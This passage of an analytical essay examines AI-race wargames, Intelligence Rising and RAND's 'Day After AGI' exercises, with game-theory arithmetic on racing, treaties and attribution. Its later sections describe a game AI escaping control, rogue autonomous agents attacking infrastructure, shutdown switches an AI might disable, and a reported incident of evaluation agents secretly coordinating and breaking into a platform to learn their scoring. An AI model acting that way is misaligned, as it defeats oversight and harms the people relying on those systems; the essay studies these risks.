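So a game in which two teams finish together is more likely than not to end badly, even if both were as careful as a team with no competitor. The rules therefore build in part of the lesson that races end badly. To restore the original 70 per cent chance of a good outcome, each of two teams would need an 84 per cent chance of a safe system, and each of three would need 89 per cent.

The players' choices can account for the rest. Suppose competition makes both teams skimp on safety research, and each team's chance falls from 70 to 60 per cent. The chance of a good ending is then 36 per cent, compared with 70 for a single careful team. Of that 34-point drop, 21 points come from adding a second roll and 13 from skimping on safety research. Someone who looked only at how the games ended could not separate the two effects.

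The rule may well be right. If one uncontrolled system could do irreparable harm, a second developer adds a second chance of disaster. But rolling separately for each system treats their failures as independent. If the companies used similar methods and missed the same flaw, their systems might be safe or unsafe together, and in the extreme case the chance of a good ending would stay at 70 per cent however many teams deployed. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that only the winner can lose control, so in their model a close finish does not add a second chance of disaster.

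Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the game typically still ends with a dice roll even after a treaty that everyone has kept, though cooperation can improve the odds and reduce the number of rolls. What players do before the roll is therefore better evidence of how people behave in a race than its result. Their choices include how much safety research to fund, whether to deploy, and whether to accept the facilitator's offer to wait.

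## Intelligence Rising: what happened in 43 games

In almost every one of the 43 games, the facilitator offered teams the option to wait because of an imminent safety concern, but no team accepted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report this in a study based on the recollections of the three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher. All three also helped design the game, and they wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games.

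### How the facilitators pooled their recollections

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the main events and ranking how prominent eleven themes had been, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states. The facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client.

Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of the forms from only that facilitator's games. The three facilitators then separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. They sorted all the answers into five main lessons, twelve clusters of recurring events and eight clusters of changed views.

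Working separately at first kept one person's confident memory from influencing what the others recalled. But the three had shared lessons throughout the four years, and at least two of them worked together in ten of the games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. They had no form for 26 of the games, and the oldest game had taken place almost four years earlier. A game that ends in a nuclear strike is also easier to remember than one with four hours of negotiation, so their recollections may make the games sound more dramatic than they were.

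The paper does not tally the 17 forms, and it mostly gives frequencies in words.

| Event | How often it happened |
| --- | --- |
| Theft of AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| Teams acting underhandedly in private while seeming honest in public | Most games |
| States racing through companies that they back | Most games |
| States racing each other directly | "A large minority of games" |
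| The side that is behind attacking the leader | "Quite a few games" |
| China invading Taiwan for its chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| A treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly | Few games |
| Use of nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delaying deployment over imminent safety concerns | No games |

"Quite a few" could mean eight of the 43 games or twenty. The cause of an event also matters, because an event that the rules force on every group is not evidence of how governments behave. The paper helps readers judge this by listing the relevant rules for most of the patterns it describes.

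### Theft and attacks on the leader

Teams hacked each other from the early turns on, to steal research or sabotage it. Some used older methods, such as bribing Chinese nationals at Western companies to hand over secrets. The thefts mattered most near the end. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research by then while the other led in cyber power, so the side with more cyber power could steal in one turn what its rival had spent years building. The victims often did not realise this could happen. Some companies and governments pooled their cyber power in defence, but they could still lose the dice roll.

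The rules explain much of this. They allow secret actions, let cyber power grow as AI advances, and can leave both sides able to deploy after a theft in the final turn. A real thief would still need enough chips and engineers to run what it had stolen. Players also left their research unguarded, partly because the rules limit policy actions. A team with two a turn would have to use half of them to take one defensive action.

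Sides that were behind used cyberattacks or military force to stop a rival's deployment when they learned that the rival was about to deploy radically transformative AI. The attacker was usually a government acting together with its country's company. China was more likely to attack when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. Military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It killed people, destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave everybody a reason to deploy in a hurry.

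A table with only "race" and "restrain" leaves out the option to attack, and adding it can change the result. In the first matrix, state A gets 4 by racing while B restrains, compared with 3 if both restrain. But A gets the 4 only if B accepts defeat. If B attacks with probability *a*, and an attack leaves A with −4, racing alone is worth 4 − 8*a* to A, which is less than 3 once *a* is above one-eighth. A small risk of attack would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, if A recognized the risk. In the games, the prospect of attack evidently did not always deter the leaders.

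Players chose to attack, but the rules gave them strong reasons to. A team that lets its rival deploy safely has lost. A team that attacks in the last turn faces no consequences, whereas real leaders would have to govern afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer another explanation: without a treaty guaranteeing each state's independence, a rival's deployment looks like a threat to the state's existence. This could apply to real governments too, but the game results don't show whether players attacked for this reason or to avoid losing.

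Players were more clearly responsible for the division into national blocs. The facilitator introduced China and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players usually sat together for most turns and planned their actions jointly, without being told to. The American government's players spent the early turns trying to persuade the American companies to cooperate with them, with less success. The choice of teams encouraged these blocs, since each government had an obvious partner. A game with a European laboratory or a Taiwanese chipmaker might have divided differently.

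### Slow governments and the fight over chips

Governments in the game usually acted too late. While companies were automating large parts of the workforce or nearing radically transformative AI, some government players were still working on misinformation and data protection. They found it hard to invent new regulations and tended to respond to problems that had already appeared. Some governments took strong action on AI safety early but then turned to other goals.

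The game's design favours the companies, but that cannot explain why the players still failed to respond after watching the same cycle several times. This is mild evidence that regulating AI is hard even for people who know the next problem is coming. But the players had about half an hour per turn and no civil servants to draft anything, while real governments have more time and staff.

Slow policy nearly always lowered global stability. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the stability score falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn because of unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China. At that pace it would reach zero, where everybody loses, in the sixth or seventh turn, about when the longest typical games end. The rules determine which concerns appear and the facilitator decides how much damage they do, so the size of the fall mostly results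 from the game's design, and the players could only slow it.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often. Players raised it because it was in the news, and more of them fought over it as computing power became scarce in the game. China sometimes blockaded the island or seized the factories, which set American companies back and occasionally helped China if it could restart production. Conflict over Taiwan rarely decided the game, because losing the chips slowed AI development without stopping it.

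That last finding depends heavily on the facilitators' judgment of how much an invasion of Taiwan would slow research. They assumed that TSMC's new factories in Arizona would be working by 2026 or 2027, but later acknowledged that 2028 was more likely and that the real effect could be worse than in their games. If they had ruled that an invasion halted American research for five years, it might have decided the outcome of many games.

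### American politics inside the game

The game differs most from a two-player matrix in its domestic politics, most visibly in elections. The American team was often preoccupied with elections, and in the turn before a presidential election it sometimes used its actions only to help the president's party win. A four-year term has two turns with two policy actions each, so a team that did this used half of the term's policy actions on the campaign.

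Elections could also undo agreements. When the presidency changed parties, the new president often dropped the previous strategy, and other teams could no longer rely on American promises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, and that such games tended to end badly.

The rules make changes of power fairly common. If the president's party stays in office on a roll of 3 or more, as in the worked turn, it loses a third of elections. An election at the end of the last turn comes too late to matter, so a four-turn game has one election that counts and a six-turn game has two. The chance that the presidency changes party in at least one of these elections is 33 per cent in the shorter game and 56 per cent in the longer one. If unrest raises the threshold to 4, the chances rise to 50 and 75 per cent. A government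 that neglects unemployment can therefore lose both the election and the treaty it had negotiated.

The dice only remove the president. The players decide what the next one does, and they portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this variation as further evidence that American political stability matters, but it is better evidence that the players were unsure what a Republican president would do. All but four of the 43 games took place while Joe Biden was president, so if they began with the real president, the first change of party would normally have been to a Republican. The facilitators may have seen too few changes from a Republican to a Democrat to compare the two.

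Gruetzemacher and colleagues published a first version of their findings in October 2024, a month before Donald Trump won the presidency. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was already happening. The new administration did change course. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, Vice-President J.D. Vance said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The game's designers can fairly count this in its favour, though anyone who had read the two parties' statements could have expected a change of policy without playing it.

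Nationalisation, a state's takeover of a company, was also usually easier for China than for the United States. Governments often attempted it towards the end of a game, either outright or through a partnership with the company. An American government had to make extra rolls for Congress and the courts, and with an even chance on each, it would succeed one time in four. China's government usually faced no such rolls, and in one example its takeover of Baidu gave it a decisive advantage in cyber power.

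American governments therefore tended to settle for partnerships. The company often kept the final say on deployment, while the state provided military protection. Players rarely used the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. By then, the companies were so rich and influential that they could usually avoid it.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially together with an international agreement, solves the coordination problem most effectively. They recommend that governments, including the US government, prepare this option early. The games offer only limited support for their conclusion, because China's better coordination partly reflects the facilitators' rulings. Nationalising a company also gives a government more direct control over AI, which is an advantage only if that government is careful.

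The finding about deceit depends less on the game's rules. Every team could act in secret, but American companies hid their actions from their government much more often than Chinese companies did. For example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. Some companies refused to develop autonomous weapons for the US government, while others agreed in exchange for resources and often kept the work secret.

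The dice did not make American companies less loyal than Chinese ones, so the difference must have come from the players. Most were from Europe and the United States, and they may have been acting out a familiar idea of obedient Chinese companies. The finding about American companies is still useful for designing treaties. A government can break a treaty it intends to keep because a company has misled it, and inspectors who check only what the government knows would miss the violation.

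The game shows much less about conflict within a government, because a team usually has only two or three players. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told TIME about a classified planning process that involved more departments, including those that might disagree about chip exports. From 2022, officials from Defense, State, Energy, Commerce and other agencies met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

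### Treaties, cheating and the decision to deploy

When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, races often led to negotiations near the end of the game. These usually either ran out of time or produced a hasty agreement that someone broke in the closing minutes. In the few games with a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly, at least one team with substantial research resources usually cheated.

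This is weaker evidence that states would break an AI treaty than it first appears. If four teams sign and each independently has a 16 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that all four comply is 0.84⁴, or just under 50 per cent, so at least one would cheat in slightly more than half of the games. "Usually at least one" is therefore compatible with each team usually keeping its word. The facilitator's secret question may also have prompted some of the cheating. The arithmetic still applies to real treaties, because every additional signatory that could build the technology is another chance for the agreement to fail.

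Although the rules rewarded effort on verification, players rarely prioritized auditing the companies. They may have preferred to spend their two actions on something that gave their own team an advantage.

The companies followed a similar pattern near the end. They spent a lot of time persuading their own government and the other country's that AI safety mattered. Many then put most of their resources into making AI more capable, and turned to safety only just before deployment. Some tried to get governments to pay for the safety research. Secrecy and the reward for finishing first encouraged this behaviour, but the rules didn't require it.

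No team waited, which may have been because the players wanted to win or because, after four hours, they wanted to see how the game ended. A real government would not have the second motive. Ignorance of the dangers is an unlikely explanation, because many of the players already knew about them and the facilitator had just reminded them.

Distrust alone could also lead a team to deploy early. Suppose a team's system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe today and an 85 per cent chance after another turn of research, while its rival's has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose too that the first deployment ends the game, and that the rival will deploy during the extra turn with probability *r*. If the team waits, the chance of a safe ending is 0.85(1 − *r*) + 0.5*r*, which is above 70 per cent only if *r* is below about 43 per cent. A team that cares only about safety may therefore deploy first if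 it thinks its rival is both careless and close behind. If the rival's system were also 70 per cent likely to be safe, waiting would never reduce the chance of a safe ending.

Teams may refuse to wait because of what they believe about each other, so a team that could inspect its rival's safety research might decide differently. An exercise could test this by giving only some groups reliable inspections, but the 43 games did not include such a comparison.

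### What came before the good endings

A handful of games went well enough to give the facilitators some optimism. In the best cases, players recognised early how serious the problem was, built trust over several turns, and then signed agreements with strict verification of both states and companies. Cooperation ranged from sharing research to common regulation.

Pausing before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services also led to better endings. Teams sometimes stopped together at that earlier stage, but no team that already had a finished system delayed deploying it because of an imminent danger. The games thus give some reason to negotiate a pause early, while each side still has relatively little to give up.

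The rules partly explain why pauses worked. A pause leaves time for safety research, which improves the odds of the final roll, so a pause that holds will improve the ending almost by definition. Role-play can't show whether real research would make advanced AI safer at a comparable rate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also concede that such caution may be less realistic than racing. The games are more informative about what players had to do to reach a pause, because the early trust and the verification came from the players themselves.

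In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. This often helped but never guaranteed a good ending. Some of these players probably held the same views outside the game, and others may have wanted the soft power that came with a good reputation.

### How the facilitators changed their minds

Running the games left the facilitators much more worried about war. They now fear that a state behind in the race would attack when its rival was about to deploy, a danger in addition to that of an uncontrolled AI. They also now think that coordination on safety research can't wait until the last moment, even if some states and companies benefit from research that others pay for.

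The most striking change in their views was that, despite their commitment to Western values, they had become more accepting over the years of China "winning" the race, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, so in the games China won, the teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Several of these games still ended in failure because the other side attacked to prevent a future shaped by Chinese values.

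Most people could accept without playing a game that losing the race while keeping one's independence is better than a global catastrophe. The games are poor evidence for the separate claim that a Chinese victory would probably be relatively safe. The players portraying Beijing were mostly Western, China faced no elections under the rules, and the facilitators made it easier for China to control its companies. Even if a facilitator watches a steady, cautious China win 20 times, that pattern may reflect the game's design more than how China would behave.

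The facilitators acknowledged that the agreement they want would be difficult to achieve. A state that had promised to respect its rivals' independence could break the promise once it had the most powerful AI, so the guarantee might have to be built into the technology. Each side would then need to inspect some of the other's most sensitive work. The parties would also have to agree on what independence means for places such as Taiwan. If China built the first system and refused to let others build their own, Western countries might have to rely on a system designed around Chinese censorship.

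They also concluded that giving governments and companies more information would not be enough, because it would not change the incentives both respond to. This fits what players did. The company players understood the safety problem well enough to explain it to governments, but most of them raced anyway.

### A game in Paris

A later game followed many of these patterns. In August 2025 TIME described an Intelligence Rising session in Paris with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the game had reached 2026 and the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

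Research breakthroughs then brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. No team spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the teams that an AI catastrophe was now only a matter of time, unless a war came first, and suggested that cooperation might still save them, but they kept racing. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful system without being sure it was safe. The system improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with new nanotechnology.

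The players themselves chose to impose the chip ban, neglect safety and, after an explicit warning, deploy the AI, so it would be unfair to say that the facilitator talked them into the disaster. But he judged that the chip ban would lead to an invasion, and the game's design set the speed of AI progress. TIME points out that the rules assume very powerful AI will arrive soon and will probably be dangerous. With a slower technology tree, the same players might have had ten more years to start on safety research.

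Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The ending served that purpose, whether or not it was likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game can change players' beliefs considerably. Players often started out worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, but were worried about catastrophe by the end. They also tended to resist the idea that a single company could become rich enough to dominate the future, even though the East India Company is a partial precedent.

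These are the facilitators' impressions, formed during and just after the games. CSER says that the team also surveys participants before and after they play, and promises publications based on the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate study of the game's influence on players, based on surveys and interviews, but it does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Until it does, nobody outside the team can check how many players changed their minds or whether the change outlasted the workshop.

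## RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises: a simulated US cabinet meeting in an AI crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give ten to sixteen players, all representing the US government, a single crisis to handle. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, two or three players usually represent a whole government. The RAND players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments and agencies meet to advise the president on security. They have no score and no rival team. At the end, they recommend a course of action to the president, who does not appear in the exercise.

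*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains why RAND chose to simulate a crisis. Experts don't agree on what AGI is, let alone how it would affect national security, so Smith and colleagues expect Washington's policy to take shape during emergencies rather than mainly in advance. If they are right, it is useful to learn beforehand what officials will wish they had in an emergency.

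### How a session runs

RAND was using its "The Day After . . ." method long before the AGI exercises. It used the method to study nuclear proliferation and later, in the 1990s, information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, players in the information warfare exercises included senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry.

An AGI session lasts two hours, and players don't have to prepare. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. In the first of two turns, an expert briefs the group on the crisis from invented intelligence reports and public news, then answers questions. The facilitator asks what the government should aim for, presents courses of action that the group's staff have supposedly drawn up, and asks what each might lead to. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and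 the group discusses it again. Finally, the group judges its own earlier advice. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.

RAND sets the events 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that technology and world politics are otherwise much as they are today. Jones defended the same method in 1964, and it is just as weak in RAND's exercises if the new technology changes the dispute.

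The exercise involves only light role-play. Someone playing the treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests and responsibilities, but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary or follow the department's official position. RAND wants players to draw on their own experience as much as to act a part.

Throughout the session, notetakers record the questions that were central to the discussion, the capabilities that players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, that players thought the government needed. They also record needs that the discussion only implied. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report on what players discussed and decided. Notetakers have to interpret the discussion, for example by deciding what a rambling argument about power stations implied, so they have some of the influence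 that a facilitator has in Intelligence Rising.

RAND writes both turns beforehand, so the players' advice in the first doesn't change the second. RAND calls the sessions tabletop exercises, but in this respect they are closer to decision games, and they fit Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' definition of a wargame only loosely. The advantage of a fixed script is that every group faces nearly the same events, so a difference between two groups' advice can't come from a die roll or a facilitator's ruling.

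The sessions are also easy to repeat because they are short and need no preparation. By October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which works out to an average of 13 to 14 people per session. The scenarios included one called Cyber Surprise and others about economic disruption and geopolitical crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten more runs, with 119 participants, about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven et al., 2026), covers 26 games that RAND held between April 2025 and May 2026. On its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now puts the total in the "hundreds".

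### Two Moonshots and the argument over which game it is

Two Moonshots is the scenario most similar to the race in the payoff matrices. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs.

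Players first had to decide what to believe. A 12-month deadline may be a serious engineering estimate or a political slogan. The company's claim is harder to judge because the company would gain from exaggerating if nobody in government could detect it. Players therefore wanted the government to have its own experts on the most advanced AI at home and abroad, and an established framework for working with the companies that build it.

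Players often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about whether the government should join the race in this way.

The disagreement depended on whether players thought being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response and gave more weight to options that might put American AI ahead at the risk of destabilising relations with China. Others worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind, and were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

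The tables at the start of this subject can show how much depends on that belief. State A gets 3 if both states restrain themselves and 1 if both race. Suppose that racing alone is worth 4 to A if its lead lasts and 2 if the lead soon disappears, and that *d* is the probability A gives to a lasting lead. Racing alone is then worth 2 + 2*d*. When *d* is above one half, this is more than 3 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below one half it is a stag hunt. Two officials who put *d* at 40 and 60 per cent might think they disagree only mildly, but mutual restraint would be stable under the first estimate and unstable under the second.

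The official at 40 per cent would still find restraint hard to justify. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above 1/(2(1 − *d*)), which is 83 per cent here. The players had just heard that China was about to spend $200 billion, so by this arithmetic almost everybody should have advised racing. Some of them advised an understanding with Beijing anyway, perhaps partly because they considered a double race much worse than its value of 1 in the table. But they were also recommending talks with China to try to raise *p*, an option the table doesn't include.

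The same RAND centre has studied the problem formally in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, whose acknowledgments single out Predd for feedback. A modeller has to set the payoffs before deriving anything from them, but participants in the simulated meetings were arguing about what the payoffs were. An American government that hasn't settled that argument can't choose a strategy as a single player in the model would.

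Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. An assessment probably could not settle this in days. Specialists can test what a system does, but how long a lead lasts also depends on how quickly rivals copy the system, whether they steal it, and whether they attack. The players' arguments may have been about as good as the evidence allowed.

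China alone does not explain the disagreement in Two Moonshots. Players also meant different things by AGI, which affected how much time they thought they had. Someone who pictures a very good office worker may think there is time to consult Congress, while someone who pictures a machine that rapidly improves itself may think that even a week is too long. Shenk and colleagues found a similar split in the pandemic scenario, where players' advice depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" for biological weapons or as something that changed the nature of the problem.

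It is less clear that the belief in a first-mover advantage caused the advice. Officials who have long wanted a tougher China policy will find the idea of a lasting lead attractive, and those who fear AI will find reasons to doubt it. RAND could test this by giving some groups an intelligence assessment that rivals will catch up within six months, and other groups an assessment that they never will. If the advice differed little between the groups, the belief was probably a justification for a view players already held.

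### Robot Insurgency and the missing culprit

A payoff matrix also depends on each state knowing who its opponent is. In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, the players don't know who their opponent is during the first turn.

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but can't say who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, the government confirms that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

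In all four runs, players argued about who was responsible, and whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's place in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
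| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Necessary partner |

The players saw that these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to open its networks for a joint search. Smith and colleagues' first finding therefore concerned rapid attribution, the ability to quickly work out who is behind an attack.

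A government that knows either China or a rogue AI is behind an attack can mobilise against China, cooperate with it, or wait for better evidence. Suppose the right response is worth 10, cooperating with China when it is the attacker is worth 0, and mobilising against an innocent China is worth −20 because it might start a war. Waiting is worth 6 whoever is guilty. If *q* is the probability that China did it, mobilising is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), which beats waiting only when *q* is above about 87 per cent.

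Waiting loses value if another attack may come tomorrow. If its value falls to 1, mobilising becomes the best choice once *q* passes 75 per cent, so a government that is 80 per cent sure would now go to the brink of war on evidence that didn't justify it before. The numbers are invented, but players described the same effect, saying that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps.

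A game theorist could build all this into a model with an unknown opponent, but would first have to think of every suspect, as RAND's designers had to when they wrote the scenario.

Some measures, which players called "no-regret" options, made sense no matter who was behind the attack. They included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are probably the most useful recommendations from the first turn, because a government can start on them before it agrees on whether China was responsible.

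In the second turn, every group said that cooperation with China would be vital, and wished that a private channel for discussing rogue AI already existed. Even with the culprit known, they also worried that China or another state might exploit the chaos, and wanted ways to deter it. A group that had recommended mobilising a week earlier would now be asking for help from the country it had threatened. The exercise includes no Chinese official, so the group faces no consequences for that threat.

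Players also proposed ways to strike back at the AI, from cutting off one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In two runs, they discussed what to ask of the public. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, but others answered that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The players didn't reach agreement in either run. In one run, someone pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would use to coordinate everything else.

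In each run, at least some players argued that AI defences would be the answer to AI cyberattacks and wanted a plan to continue AI development during the emergency, even though uncontrolled AI had caused it. This suggests that a disaster wouldn't necessarily persuade governments to slow down, although many AI safety advocates hope that such a warning would.

A much smaller event soon gave the scenario some support. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

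This makes it harder to dismiss the idea of many agents coordinating an attack that nobody ordered, though the agents broke into a software platform and did not take over factories or waterworks. RAND's players had asked for a way to tell whether an AI's attack was accidental or intentional. This incident does not fit neatly into either category, because the agents meant to break in but their developer had not meant them to. Establishing such agents' motives also requires access to their messages and reasoning, which the company that ran them holds.

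### What the players could not order

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and RAND consultant, gave the classic account of why a government may fail to act as a single decision-maker. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains the crisis with three models. The first treats a state as one rational actor that chooses whatever best serves its aims, as a payoff matrix does.

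Allison's organisational process model treats the government as a collection of organisations with their own routines. Leaders can choose only from what these organisations know how to do, and the organisations carry out the choice in their usual way. In the bureaucratic politics model, leaders with different goals and different amounts of power bargain, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

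For example, in October 1962, ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found the Soviet missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over whose pilots should fly. A matrix that treats "the United States looks for missiles" as one move would leave out this delay.

Historians and political scientists have criticised Allison's work on many points. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis did not explain it and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved. Routines can also help an organisation act sensibly when it has little time to think, and a president can overrule quarrelling subordinates. Allison's models are still useful for classifying the bureaucratic friction that RAND's players described,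 since the players ran into some kinds much more than others.

Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down infected machines, but the government had no routine for this, and players doubted that it could do so on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were in use across the country, which were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely. When they needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they used the sectors that the Department of Homeland Security already defines as critical. Allison's organisational model would predict this, because it expects organisations to rely on what they already have in place. However, the list only names broad sectors such as water, so players couldn't use it to decide which plants to disconnect.

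Even with a better list, the government would need other people's cooperation. Private companies employ most of the AI experts, and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the information about what the AI is doing. Foreign manufacturers built some of the robots. In Two Moonshots, the government couldn't tell whether AGI existed without checking a company's claim to have built it. These companies are harder for a president to control than the officials and agencies Allison wrote about, because a president can dismiss the head of an agency. Cooperation from one company may not be enough. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the government loses its leverage when a competitor openly releases an equally capable model.

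Players were also unsure who could order what, and by what mechanism the government would get a company to switch off its products. In the two runs that discussed building shutdown switches into products beforehand, players raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted whether officials could work with so many manufacturers. Some thought the switch would have to be physical, since an AI that controls a machine's software might disable a software switch. Players also couldn't say how much their emergency measures would harm the economy. Without knowing this, a committee may be unable to judge whether a shutdown would do more harm than the crisis.

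The players in Two Moonshots who believed most firmly in a first-mover advantage wanted the government to act so fast that it would have to bypass its usual processes. Some of those processes only waste time, but others let a sceptical department ask whether the company's system is AGI, or whether intelligence about the Chinese programme comes from a reliable source. The officials most convinced of the threat would be removing the step most likely to reveal a mistake about it. A mathematical model that treats bureaucratic friction only as delay would leave out this benefit.

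The exercises showed much less sign of bureaucratic politics. The disagreements that Smith and colleagues describe are about beliefs, such as who launched the attack or whether civilians can help, rather than fights between cabinet secretaries for their departments. The light role-play probably explains much of this, because the players have no budgets to protect or rivals to embarrass and have known one another's official positions for less than two hours.

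Domestic politics is also mostly absent from the simulated cabinet meeting. Intelligence Rising includes elections and attempts at nationalisation, whereas in Robot Insurgency the public matters mainly because it might panic. The economic games give domestic politics more attention. Their players came from business and civil society as well as government, and according to Shenk, Girven and colleagues, players in nearly every game warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of a job. They wanted preparations for a period in which the economy, the government's legitimacy and its control over the technology might all break down. An official who had to deal with that and a Chinese moonshot at the same time would face a harder task than the players in either scenario.

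### Advice that nobody carries out

Players in these exercises can foresee and discuss friction, but they don't experience it. A player who recommends disconnecting a power station doesn't have to telephone the company, wait for a lawyer's opinion or find out that the person with the password is unavailable. Players might say that a shutdown would be slow, but they can't discover during the session that it takes a month. In Grierson's game of 1905, by contrast, the planners had to ship the army across the Channel and ran into the delay themselves.

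The exercises are therefore closest to structured interviews with experts. Such testimony can be valuable, because a former deputy secretary who says that no shutdown plan exists may know this to be true. But its value depends on who is speaking, and the mix of officials and researchers changed considerably between runs of Robot Insurgency.

The questions strongly influence some findings. RAND asks which capabilities and playbooks the government needs, so every group produces a list. Nobody tells the players what secure communications would cost or makes them give up backup systems to pay for them. Players would probably have wanted more preparation after almost any crisis. Their answers were more useful to a government when they ranked one need above the rest, as they did with biological surveillance in the pandemic scenario.

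The script also included the two most prominent themes of Robot Insurgency, attribution and shutdowns. In the first turn, RAND asked players to decide, among other things, how to respond when they couldn't tell who had attacked, and in the scenario the government was already considering a shutdown of digital systems. All four groups discussed both issues. If an issue came up in only half of all such meetings, four groups out of four would raise it about 6 per cent of the time. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that most groups given this script will raise these issues, but poor evidence that the issues would dominate a real crisis.

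Points that the script didn't supply deserve more weight, even when only one group made them. For example, the group in one of the four runs warned that the AI might control the government's own communications, a problem that could defeat nearly every plan the other groups made. The number of groups that mentioned a problem is a poor measure of its importance when the exercise is meant to find what others have overlooked.

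The largest gap in the exercises is that nobody plays China. Schelling's definition of a game requires at least two separate centres of decision, and a Day After session has only one. Players read about China's $200 billion programme in a paragraph of their briefing, but no one explains what Beijing hopes to gain from it, and no one on the Chinese side sees or misreads the American response. When players say that they would seek an understanding with China, or its help against a rogue AI, nobody can refuse, demand concessions over Taiwan or suspect a trick. The exercises can therefore show that some American officials would want to cooperate, but not whether their offer would succeed.

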